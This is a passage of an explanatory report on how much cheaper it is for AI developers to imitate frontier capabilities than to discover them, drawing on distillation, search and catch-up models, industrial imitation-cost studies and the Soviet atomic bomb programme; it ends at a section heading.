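# How much cheaper it is to imitate than to discover in AI, and whether leaders can stop it

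## What a follower copies and how the saving is measured

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of examples to produce text, computer code and other output. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models, and other companies usually build something comparable later. In this report, the leader is the developer that first reaches a capability, and a follower is one that reaches it later with the leader's example available. The same company can lead in one capability and follow in another. A follower has less to find out for itself. The question is how much money and time this saves, and whether the leader or a government can prevent the saving.

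If catching up is cheap, a lead in AI is short-lived and hard to profit from. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that firms may have little incentive to develop an innovation that others can imitate for much less than it cost to develop, as the economist Edwin Mansfield notes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. AI companies have kept investing, but the newsletter Silicon Continent, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, describes them as forced to reinvest every dollar in the next model, because any company that stops to collect profits loses the lead.

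If catching up is expensive, the leader can widen its lead. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has modelled two economies competing over very advanced AI, with gaps in technology, in how widely each uses it, and in hardware. RAND uses the model to study when feedback among those gaps turns a temporary lead into a lasting limit on what the rival can do.

### How developers make a large language model

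Most of the work comes before the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, test which ideas work, and train models that they never release, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The computing used for this earlier work is called experiment compute.

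The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred independent experts wrote at the request of governments, describes the stages that follow. Developers collect text and other material, filter it and remove duplicates. In the next stage, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. With text, it repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a model that has broad knowledge but applies it inconsistently.

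Developers instill this discipline in post-training, in two ways. In the first, they show the model questions with good answers, and it learns to answer in the same manner. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, with no teacher's answer to copy. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes one version of RL. For each question, the model wrote sixteen answers, and a program checked the final results. Each answer's score was its reward minus the average reward of the sixteen, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose four of the sixteen are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1 (leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting). The four right answers score about +1.7 and the twelve wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones and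 less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones. This takes a lot of computing, since the model has to write all those attempts, and somebody has to supply tasks whose answers a program can check.

Finally, the developer releases the model. It can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an API, which lets outside software send requests and receive answers, or it can publish the weights. A follower gets far more from a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

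### What there is to take

The least a follower can take is feasibility knowledge, which means knowing that something can be done without knowing how. This is valuable because most research directions fail, and a developer at the frontier cannot be sure that a given direction will work, however much it spends. Once a competitor succeeds, others can justify spending money on the same goal that would have been reckless to spend before. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this the "four minute mile" effect, a name borrowed from athletics.

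A follower can also copy the method, which includes the data, rewards and settings a developer used and which obvious ideas turned out to be useless. Methods spread through papers, rumours, researchers who change employers, and products, whose behaviour gives a patient observer some clues about how their makers built them. Economists use the term "spillover" for knowledge that one developer pays for and others use without paying. Spillovers are rarely quite free, because a firm needs skill and research of its own, known as absorptive capacity, before it can use what others have discovered.

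The third thing a follower can copy is the output of the leader's model. This is peculiar to this industry, because language models both produce text and are trained on it. A follower can buy answers from the leader's model and use them as training examples. This practice is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student. The answers replace examples that the follower would otherwise have paid people to write or reached by long trial and error. The follower still needs chips and a pretrained model to use as the student, but if the teacher's weights are public, it can start from those and avoid paying for pretraining as well.

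Reasoning models show how these mix. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The announcement reported that results kept improving with more RL and more time spent thinking. This gave competitors evidence of feasibility and a strong hint about method, but the announcement left out the training tasks, the reward design and nearly everything else an engineer would want. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of each trace, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other models trained on its reasoning, which is the natural reading. Several developers still released reasoning models within months. One of them, DeepSeek, published its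 RL method and the model's weights, which gave later developers evidence of feasibility, the method and access to outputs all at once.

The cost of copying o1 therefore depends on when the follower started and what was available by then.

### Cost, development time and lag

The imitation cost ratio is the follower's cost of reaching a capability divided by the leader's cost of reaching it first. A ratio of 0.3 means the follower paid 30 cents for every dollar the leader spent. Mansfield, whose group first measured such ratios, counted all costs on both sides: applied research, product specification, prototype construction, plant and equipment, manufacturing and marketing startup, and getting around any patent.

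With AI, it is easy to leave out some of the spending by accident. In an invented example, a leader spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on the final training run, while a follower spends $100 million on each. The imitation cost ratio compares the whole programmes, so it is $200 million divided by $1 billion, or 0.2. Comparing only the final runs gives 1, as if copying had saved nothing. Comparing the follower's final run with the leader's whole programme, which is the comparison that makes headlines, gives 0.1 and overstates the saving.

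The ratio of development times compares how long the imitator and the innovator each took. Mansfield measured both times from the start of the firm's applied research on the product to the date the product went on sale. A developer can shorten this time by spending more, so time and cost need not move together.

The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it, regardless of when either began. In practice, analysts estimate it from release dates and test scores. For example, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, takes an open-weight model's release date and subtracts the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high on the same index.

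Lag is easy to confuse with development time, but it also depends on when the follower starts. If the follower starts d months after the leader, the lag is d plus the follower's development time minus the leader's. If the leader needed 24 months, a follower that starts the day the leader finishes and needs 6 months has a time ratio of 0.25 and a lag of 6 months. If the leader keeps the result quiet for 3 months, the same follower has the same ratio but a lag of 9 months. A competitor that started independently in the leader's twelfth month and needs 14 months finishes only 2 months behind, with a time ratio of nearly 0.6. So a short lag may mean that copying is fast, or that two laboratories had the same idea at about the same time and hardly copied at all.

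Release dates also leave out the time a developer keeps a finished model secret. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. If leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do, a lag calculated from release dates will be too short.

The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. It doesn't measure how much the leader has improved since then, so Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models reports a gap in points on its capability index as well as a lag in months. If leaders speed up, the gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

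### Costs that fall for everyone

A low cost ratio does not prove copying, which is the main difficulty with nearly every cost comparison in the field. Over time, chips deliver more computing per dollar, software improves, and training methods get more efficient, so a developer that reaches a capability two years late pays less for it even if it has never read a competitor's paper or queried a competitor's model.

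In principle, the effect of imitation can be separated from the effect of time. Suppose the leader spent $100 million, the follower spent $10 million two years later, and a developer working at that later date without the leader's example would have needed $25 million. The raw ratio of 0.1 is then 0.25 for the passage of time (25/100) multiplied by 0.4 for the leader's example (10/25). Only the 0.4 reflects imitation. Calculating it requires the $25 million figure, which nobody ever observes, because no serious developer works without knowing what the others have done.

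The two parts also overlap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes the fall in computing needed for a fixed capability to a mixture of advances shared across the field, techniques that belong to one developer, and innovations in single models. The shared advances often came from a leader. Google researchers, for example, devised the transformer, the network design that most current models use. Excluding all shared progress therefore excludes some real spillover, while including all of it credits the follower with copying things that the leader had copied too. A workable rule is to count as imitation only what a given leader added on the way to a given capability, though the published numbers seldom allow anyone to apply it cleanly.

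The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls over time, but the cost of reaching the frontier can rise at the same time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives an example for the cost of running models. If the price of computing falls tenfold, but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computing, the best available performance costs ten times more than before. A follower content with last year's level of capability benefits from the falling cost. One that wants to keep up with the frontier faces rising costs, and savings that reach every developer do not help it much, because the leader has them too. Epoch AI makes this point about computing power, noting that when a technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold.

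### Catching up and overtaking

A follower can copy very cheaply and still never catch up, partly because training takes time. Epoch AI notes that even if a follower completely understood a new model on the day of release, it would still have to do its own training run, which might take three months, while the leader moved on. If this happens with each new model, the follower stays one model behind even though it pays only a tenth of the price each time.

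In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes this with a small model of two competing countries. The follower's speed is the sum of its own research, a, and what it absorbs from the leader, which Gan assumes is a fixed share δ of the gap between them. Because the follower absorbs more as the gap widens, the gap approaches (v − a)/δ if the leader advances at a steady speed v.

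In an invented example, a leader gains 10 points a year on an index of capability. A follower gains 2 points a year from its own research, and copying adds points at a yearly rate equal to the gap between them. The gap settles at 8 points. The follower then improves as fast as the leader, with four fifths of its gains coming from copying, and trails by just under ten months. Making copying twice as effective halves the gap to 4 points and the lag to just under five months. No improvement in copying can close the gap completely, because copying adds nothing when there is no gap. The follower overtakes only if its own research outpaces the leader, which in this example requires the leader to slow to less than 2 points a year.

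The same mechanism makes a lead last longer than the lag suggests. Gan defines catch-up time as the number of months the leader could stop work entirely and still be ahead. In the first version of the example, that is about nineteen months, twice the lag, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer and depends on its own slow research for the last stretch. The factor of two comes from assuming that copying is smooth and proportional to the gap. Real transfers happen irregularly, when somebody releases a model or publishes a paper, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

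Catching up and overtaking are therefore different achievements, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot push the frontier forward by itself. Epoch AI similarly says that a developer with little computing power has a chance of passing richer competitors only if it innovates faster than they do, while replicating their ideas and training on their models' outputs mainly help it catch up. Catching up is still useful as a starting point for overtaking. Secrecy makes overtaking harder. According to *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), when the best models are closed, their owners can keep refining them gradually, but outsiders have to surpass something they cannot see and depend more on rare leaps.

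Many people expect a leader to become impossible to catch once its models begin to build their own successors. Parker Whitfill, in a forum post, describes how a follower could still benefit from the leader's progress. Suppose GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower would be using the leader's model to do research, with no need to imitate its answers, and in Gan's terms its own research would speed up along with the leader's. Whether that would be enough to overtake the leader depends on how much computing power the follower can give the model, and on whether the leader sells access to its best model.

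## Economic theory: why copying can cost less and when it does not

A follower saves money mainly by skipping the leader's failures. A simple search model shows how much this can save. Suppose a developer faces many research projects that look equally promising, but only a share π of them are feasible. The developer runs experiments on a project until it either works or clearly doesn't, which costs S in both cases. If the project works, the developer then pays F for the final training run.

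If a quarter of the projects are feasible, the leader has to search four on average to find one that works. If the feasible share is π, it has to search 1/π, so its expected cost per success is S/π + F. A follower that knows only that a particular project is feasible still has to work out how to do it, but it searches once and pays S + F. A follower that has the leader's method pays R + F, where R is the cost of reimplementing the method on its own machines.

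If S = $200 million, π = 1/4, F = $50 million and R = $10 million, the leader expects to pay $850 million. A follower that knows only that the project is feasible pays $250 million, and one that also has the method pays $60 million, so their imitation cost ratios are 0.29 and 0.07. Knowing that the project is feasible saves $600 million, the price of three failed searches, while having the method saves another $190 million. Feasibility knowledge saves more than the method does as long as no more than half of all projects are feasible. On these assumptions, a leader that keeps its methods secret but advertises its results still lets followers capture most of the saving.

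That conclusion depends on the follower knowing which project worked, and an announcement may reveal only that somebody has reached the goal. If the follower knows only that one of four routes works, it will try two and a half on average and pay $550 million, a ratio of 0.65. Hints are valuable because they shorten the list of routes to try. OpenAI gave such a hint when it said that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning.

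Knowing that a result is feasible doesn't reduce F, and neither does knowing the method. A follower that could reimplement the method for free would still pay $50 million. Of the things a follower can take from the leader, only the model's answers (through distillation) or its published weights reduce F.

The $850 million is also an average. One time in four, the leader's first project works and the leader spends $250 million, the same as a follower with only feasibility knowledge. Something similar happens when several developers search at once. If four developers try one project each and only one succeeds, they spend $850 million in total, but the winner spends $250 million. A follower that then spends $250 million has a cost ratio of 1 against the winner, which makes the winner's example look worthless even though the follower took none of the risk. The first developer to succeed is often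 the lucky one, so its own accounts understate what the discovery would cost without its example.

### Copying takes research

The model treats R as small and the same for everyone. The main reason to doubt this comes from two papers by the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. *Innovation and Learning* (1989) argued that firms do research partly to learn from competitors. *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) added that a firm's ability to absorb outside knowledge comes largely from what it already knows.

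In symbols, a firm's new knowledge is M + γ(θK + T). M is what its own research produces, K is what its rivals' research produces, θ is the share of K that leaks out, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of this outside knowledge it can use, and it rises with M. Suppose θK + T is 100 units. A firm that produces 10 units itself and can absorb a fifth of the outside knowledge ends up with 30. If it doubles its own research to 20 units, and this raises γ to a half, it ends up with 70. Of the 40 extra units, 30 come from other people's work, which the firm could absorb only because it did more research itself.

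How steeply γ rises depends on the field. According to Cohen and Levinthal, a firm's own research matters more for absorbing outside knowledge when that knowledge is complex, is not aimed at the firm's needs, builds on earlier findings, advances quickly, and is mostly unwritten. Language models fit most of this description. *Old Moats for New Models*, an essay by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj on competition in generative AI, points out that the science behind the models is standard university material, but that choosing an architecture, preparing the data and setting the training parameters take craft and a lot of trial and error. The essay compares this with recombinant DNA, where the science was open but the technique spread slowly for years because newcomers had to learn it at the bench from the pioneers.

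So the $10 million in the example may be what copying costs a developer that already has a good research group. Suppose such a group costs $300 million to build. A newcomer that builds one to copy a single result pays $360 million, and its ratio is 0.42 instead of 0.07. If it uses the group to copy ten results, each costs $90 million and the ratio falls to 0.11. Copying is therefore cheap for firms that do it regularly, and those firms are similar to leaders.

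Cohen and Levinthal thought hiring experts would help a newcomer only up to a point, because new technical staff take a long time to become useful and much of what they need to know is specific to the firm. Azoulay and colleagues are more hopeful about AI and expect engineers who change jobs to spread know-how as talent becomes less scarce. Pausing investment is riskier, because in a fast-moving field a firm that stops may never get back in, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. The firm no longer knows enough to see which new developments matter, and the knowledge it skipped makes each later step more expensive.

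The evidence for this is indirect. Cohen and Levinthal examined research spending between 1975 and 1977 in 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more where there is much to learn and learning is hard. Spending rose more with the relevance of basic science, which takes more work to apply, than with the relevance of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more of it leaked to rivals, although this result weakened under one of the statistical methods. The firms behaved as if copying required research, but the study did not measure how much copying cost them.

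### Copying gets harder near the frontier

R may also depend on how much the follower has already copied. In the growth model in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995), poorer countries catch up with richer ones because copying is cheaper than innovation "over some range". A follower copies the easy ideas first, leaving those that are hardest to transfer, so each copy costs more than the one before. The follower grows fast when it is far behind and slows as it approaches the leader.

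Suppose discovering an idea costs 100 and copying one costs 20/(1 − x), where x is the share of the leader's ideas that the follower has already copied. The first copy costs 20. Once the follower has copied half the ideas, the next copy costs 40, and at four fifths it costs 100, as much as a discovery. Beyond that point the follower would do better to do original research, if it can. The formula is only illustrative, but copying will start out cheaper than discovery and end up more expensive whenever its cost starts below that of discovery and rises above it.

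A low cost ratio for a two-year-old capability is therefore weak evidence about the cost of copying the leader's newest model. In Gan's model of catching up, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each year. If copying gets more expensive as the gap narrows, that share falls and the follower settles further behind.

AI may not work this way. Barro and Sala-i-Martin were writing about countries, which have a large stock of old technology to copy. In AI the stock changes quickly, and a method that is hard to copy in the month of its release may be easy to copy a year later, once someone has published a paper or a working program. If so, the cost of copying an idea depends more on how new it is than on how many others have already been copied. A follower close to the frontier faces high costs either way, because everything it still lacks is new. Distillation seems to be an exception. A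 company that sells access to its best model charges a listed price for answers, whether the customer is far behind or close. The benefit does shrink near the frontier, because a student model gains less from a teacher model that is only slightly better.

### Who pays for the first discovery

Cheap copying benefits those who copy and, in one sense, everyone. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reasoned that because information costs very little to pass on, it is efficient to let everyone use it for free once it exists. But doing so leaves little incentive to produce it.

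Selling the information doesn't solve this, because any buyer can reproduce it at little cost and become a competing seller. Buyers also can't judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. Keeping it secret works only partly, because using information in a product tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow concluded that private firms will invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose results are useful mainly as a starting point for other inventors. Legal protection helps the inventor, but to the extent that it succeeds, too few people use the invention.

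In the search model, suppose the new capability earns $1,200 million for a developer that sells it alone, and $500 million for each of two developers that compete. A leader that sells alone can expect a profit of $350 million after paying its $850 million in costs. If a follower gets the method at once, the leader expects to lose $350 million, while the follower makes $440 million. A leader that foresees this won't start, so the follower will have nothing to copy.

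The leader's incentive depends on how long the follower takes to arrive as well as on the imitation cost. If the leader has the market to itself for the first half of the product's earning life, it takes in $600 million in that half and $250 million in the second, and breaks even. A follower that copies for almost nothing but arrives late may do the leader less harm than one that pays nearly full price and arrives in a month.

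Two later arguments are more hopeful for innovators. Cohen and Levinthal noted that knowledge leaking between firms in an industry can encourage research, since a firm has to do research to benefit from the leaks. This effect is strongest where learning is hard and where a rival's progress does little damage to the firm's own profits. The leading AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, so the second condition probably doesn't hold for them. The economist Emeric Henry points out that innovators also make their products hard to reverse-engineer, and that imitators who have paid to get past such a barrier have a reason to maintain it against the next imitator. In Henry's model, the barriers that bring the innovator the most profit are generally expensive and do not protect well, so an imperfect barrier may still be worth having.

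### Waiting for someone else to go first

If following is more profitable than leading, a firm may wait for a rival to take the risk. Dasgupta (1988), in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*, calls this a waiting game, as opposed to a race. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied two firms that could each develop an innovation which might later spread to the other. The usual results about rivalry in research may not hold when the other firm also gains from the discovery. Katz and Shapiro found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but major ones only if imitation is difficult.

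In *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation*, Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar (2008) analyzed the incentive to wait in detail. In the simplest version, two firms each have a promising project of their own that succeeds with probability p. Both can see whether an attempt succeeds, and either can copy a success. A firm that has committed to a project cannot switch. A success is worth Π₁ to a firm that has it alone and Π₂ to each firm if both have it. Copying a proven success is worth more than trying an unproven project (Π₂ > pΠ₁).

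With the profits used above and p = 1/4, a firm that goes first expects a quarter of $500 million, or $125 million, because the other firm will copy any success almost at once. The firm that waits also gets that $125 million, since it copies when the first firm succeeds. When the first firm fails (three times in four), the second tries its own project and has the market to itself if that works. This adds $225 million, for a total of $350 million. The only drawback of waiting is the delay. If r is the yearly discount rate, a firm whose rival is about to try does better to wait as long as the delay is shorter than ln(Π₂/Π₁ + 1 − p)/r. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that is about eighteen months. In this model, a firm spends no money on an attempt and gives up only the chance to do something else, so an expensive search would make waiting even more attractive.

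Both firms want to go second, so unless they can agree on who goes first, each picks its moment partly at random and research starts late. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the loss to society can be arbitrarily large as a share of what the best arrangement would produce. Their remedy is a patent that lets others copy in exchange for a fixed payment. The innovator gets the money only if it succeeds and somebody copies it, which rewards going first without preventing useful copying. Research subsidies generally cannot do this. AI has no close equivalent to such a patent. A follower that distils a model through an API does pay the leader, but the price is set for ordinary customers and may be unrelated to the cost of the discovery.

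AI developers, however, have not waited but have spent heavily to be first. By Katz and Shapiro's reasoning, this suggests that major advances are harder to imitate than they look, or that leaders expect to earn their money before imitators arrive. According to Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, firms wait for one another to go first when imitation costs little and race to be first when it costs a lot. Lockout is another reason to keep investing, since a firm that waits too long may lose the ability to copy. Leaders may also expect to profit from something other than the idea.

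### Profiting from an idea that others can copy

The economist David Teece addressed that last possibility in a framework published in 1986. As Azoulay and colleagues summarise it, an innovator's profit depends on how well it can control the knowledge and on who owns the complementary assets, meaning whatever else a firm needs to turn the knowledge into something customers will buy, such as factories, distribution, regulatory expertise and a trusted brand. Assets that anyone can buy don't protect anyone's profit, but if the assets are specialised and a few firms hold them, those firms can collect the profit even when everybody understands the invention. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of synthetic insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after patents on their formulations expired.

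Azoulay and colleagues think patents protect AI weakly, because Google researchers had disclosed the broad design of the transformer in a public paper, much AI research may be too abstract to patent, and the patent office works more slowly than the field. They think secrecy and craft protect better, but they expect neither to keep determined entrants out for long. They expect lasting advantage to come from six complementary assets: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve a model to users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and feedback from many users. Writing around 2024, they forecast that a few large firms would control the main models while newcomers built applications on top. To indicate the scale of computing involved, they cited Meta's plan to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth roughly $10 billion at retail.

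In the search model, complementary assets affect what a follower can earn, because a copied model still needs machines to run on and customers to use it. They also make F differ between companies. A company with idle chips may pay $50 million for a final run, while one that has to rent chips in a shortage pays more or can't get them at all. R + F can be a small fraction of the leader's cost and still be out of reach for most firms.

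Azoulay and colleagues describe a natural experiment. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to Llama, a language model whose weights it had not made public, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Within weeks, university groups and hobbyists had built chatbots on them. By the end of 2023, 30 per cent of the language models that startups and academic groups had introduced were based on Llama or its direct descendants. According to an internal Google document that leaked that spring, outsiders were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million.

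The $100 excludes what Meta paid to train Llama. The outsiders started with a finished pretrained model, so they avoided most of F and did not have to rediscover how to make one. The episode shows that building on someone else's weights is cheap, but not that reproducing them is. As Teece's framework would suggest, the leak did not stop customers from adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies could lose control of some of the knowledge and still keep their customers. The forecast that newcomers would stay in applications has held up less well, since DeepSeek built its own reasoning model and published the weights. That does not show that DeepSeek can profit from the model as an incumbent could.

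### What theory leaves open

The direction of these effects is fairly clear, but their size depends on four numbers that theory cannot supply. Changing one at a time in the example gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Leader's expected cost ($ million) | Ratio with feasibility knowledge only | Ratio with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| π = 1/20 (few projects work) | 4,050 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
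| π = 3/4 (most projects work) | 317 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| R = $150 million (hard to reimplement) | 850 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| F = $500 million (expensive final run) | 1,300 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Competitors learn little from an announcement when most projects work, because they could have guessed the result. When R is nearly as large as S, publishing the method gives away little beyond the announcement, so a leader loses less by being open. If the final run accounts for most of the cost, keeping either the result or the method secret is not worth much, and the leader should worry most about distillation.

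Company accounts and estimates of computing use give some idea of F and of total spending on experiments. Teams that have reproduced a published result can report what they spent, which is the closest available measure of R, but they rarely count the years of research that made them able to do it. Studies of other industries have measured overall imitation cost ratios but not their components. The success rate π is the hardest to observe because developers seldom publish lists of their failed projects.

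## Imitation costs measured in other industries and in weapons programmes

In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of what it costs to imitate a product. They gathered figures on 48 recent products from major firms in the American Northeast. On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 per cent of the time.

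*コピーの実態* (Nishimura 2018), a Japanese review of research on copying, reproduces the study's tables. Of the 48 products, 19 were chemicals, 16 were drugs, 10 came from electronics and 3 from machinery. Twenty-eight had cost at least $1 million to develop, and about 70 per cent were patented. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what a rival would have to spend. Mansfield judged these estimates reliable, but a firm can only guess at a rival's costs, and products that nobody has copied yet may be harder to copy.

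The average hides a wide spread:

| Imitation cost ratio | Number of products |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 13 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 or more | 7 |

Products that were cheap to copy were usually also quick to copy, with a correlation of 0.8 between the cost and time ratios. The seven products in the bottom row cost at least as much to copy as to invent. Mansfield found that these imitations were no better than the originals. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products, which the imitator had to acquire before it could start.

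The cost ratio differed little between industries. It was below 0.8 for 63 per cent of the chemicals, 63 per cent of the drugs and 69 per cent of the electronic and mechanical products. How the innovator had spent its money mattered more. In the regression that Nishimura reports, each extra percentage point of the innovator's spending that went on applied research lowered the ratio by about 0.7 of a point. Products that needed clinical trials for the American drug regulator had a ratio 31 points higher. An imitator can skip much of the research, which is part of S in the previous section's search model, but it has to run its own trials, which are part of F.

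Mansfield's definition of cost makes copying look more expensive than it would in a comparison of whole research programmes. It includes factories and marketing, which an imitator has to pay for too, so the ratio for research alone was probably lower. It also covers only spending on the product itself. If the innovator had abandoned three other projects before this one worked, their cost would apparently not be counted, even though avoiding such failures is the main thing a follower gains.

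Patents usually gave innovators only modest protection. Within four years of launch, rivals had imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products. Firms estimated that a patent had raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 per cent overall, and by about 30 per cent in drugs, 10 per cent in chemicals and 7 per cent in electronics and machinery. The effect was larger in drugs because a competent chemist can often work out what is in a pill quickly and cheaply, so the patent is the main obstacle to copying. For two unpatented products, the firms thought a patent would have made copying cheaper, because they would have had to publish what they were keeping secret.

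### A survey of research managers

Forty-eight products from four industries is a small sample. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, covered far more ground with softer data. They asked 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of business what was typical of their industry, including what a capable rival would have to spend to duplicate an innovation, as a share of the innovator's research and development cost. The answers for the median industry were:

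| New product | Cost of duplicating it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 1–3 years |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 1–3 years |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 1–3 years |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 6–12 months |

These figures are close to Mansfield's, although the method was quite different. They also show that major innovations are harder to copy than ordinary ones. For a major patented product, managers in 42 of 127 industries thought a rival would have to spend more than the innovator had, or could not duplicate the product in time to matter. Managers in most industries thought only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation at all.

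The answers are managers' opinions, given on rough scales. Managers in the same industry disagreed so much about cost that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. The survey is therefore better evidence about manufacturing in general than about in which industries imitation is cheap.

Levin and colleagues also asked how firms protect what they invent. On a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), managers gave patents on new products an average of 4.3, secrecy 3.6, lead time 5.4, moving quickly down the learning curve (getting better at making the product through practice) 5.1, and sales and service 5.6. For production processes, which a firm can hide inside its own factory, secrecy scored 4.3 and patents 3.5. Most firms relied on being early and staying ahead rather than on preventing copying. A language model is partly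 like a product and partly like a process, because customers can test the model freely but the training process stays inside the company.

Managers also rated independent research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, ahead of taking products apart, buying licences or hiring the rival's staff. This is what the theory of absorptive capacity would predict. Copying a product takes longer than understanding how it works. Levin and colleagues cite a later survey by Mansfield in which the usual answer in nine industries out of ten was that rivals understood a new product within six to twelve months. Duplicating a major new product took one to three years.

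Some products were expensive to copy even though patents protected them poorly. Guided missiles were one example, presumably because taking apart something so complex is a lot of work. The economist F. M. Scherer (2015) gives airliners as another. An imitator may have to spend as much time and money as the first manufacturer did.

### Market pioneers often fail

The first firm to sell a product often loses to a later one, and people sometimes cite this as evidence about the cost of copying. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers failed. The firms that led their markets early in the category's growth entered an average of thirteen years after the pioneer.

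Earlier research had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, largely because of its sampling. Two of the main databases contained only surviving businesses, so pioneers that went bankrupt were missing. One of the two also let firms classify themselves, and 52 per cent said they were among the pioneers of their market. A successful firm whose predecessor has vanished may come to believe it was first. Golder and Tellis instead used sources published at the time to identify the pioneers. Their results still depend on how they define each category. For instance, they count Xerox as a follower in copiers, while others treat it as the pioneer of a new kind of copier.

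Golder and Tellis measured market success, not development cost. In their account of mainframe computers, Remington-Rand made the first sale in 1951, IBM entered in 1953, and IBM dominated the market by 1955. But IBM may have spent more on development than Remington-Rand and won through its sales force. A pioneer can also lose to a rival that copied nothing, because customers' tastes changed or the pioneer stopped investing. For AI, the study is a reason not to assume that being first secures the market, but it can't be used to calculate an imitation cost ratio.

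### What the Soviet Union gained from the American bomb

In August 1945 every government learned that an atomic bomb worked. The Soviet Union soon had a published guide to the American programme and stolen design documents, so its own programme shows how much work can remain for a follower that knows nearly everything.

Knowing that a bomb was feasible mainly affected how much the Soviet government was willing to spend. It had run a small project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov since 1943. Two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under the secret-police chief Lavrenti Beria and gave the project priority for labour and materials.

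The Smyth Report, an official American history published six days after Hiroshima, described the methods for producing uranium-235 and plutonium and showed which had worked. That was valuable because the Americans had pursued several methods at once without knowing which would succeed. The report omitted how the plutonium bomb was detonated, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, where the American bombs were designed, had already passed that on to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design.

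The first Soviet atomic bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin's decision to build it. The Americans had needed just under three years, counting from the Army's takeover of the project in August 1942 to the first test in July 1945. Despite all the help it had, the Soviet project took about 1.4 times as long as the American one.

The breakdown of American spending explains much of this. The United States spent roughly $1.9 billion on the bomb by the end of 1945. About five sixths went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, and about 4 per cent went on Los Alamos. Fuchs's documents could save Soviet designers part of the work done at Los Alamos, but could not supply the plutonium. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, produce graphite pure enough for a reactor, run an experimental reactor (December 1946), start a production reactor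 (mid-1948) and build a chemical plant to separate the plutonium. Kurchatov's scientists also had to check the stolen information, which might have been wrong or planted.

The comparison understates how much the Soviet Union gained from the American example, because the United States had the world's largest economy and the Soviet Union had just fought a ruinous war on its own territory. Without that example, the Soviet Union might have needed far longer. Historians commonly estimate that espionage alone saved it a year or two.

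Britain had a different advantage, the practical experience that some twenty of its scientists had gained at Los Alamos. In January 1947 the British government decided to build a bomb, and it tested one in October 1952, nearly six years later. It had less money than either of the others, and it too had to build its own reactors.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

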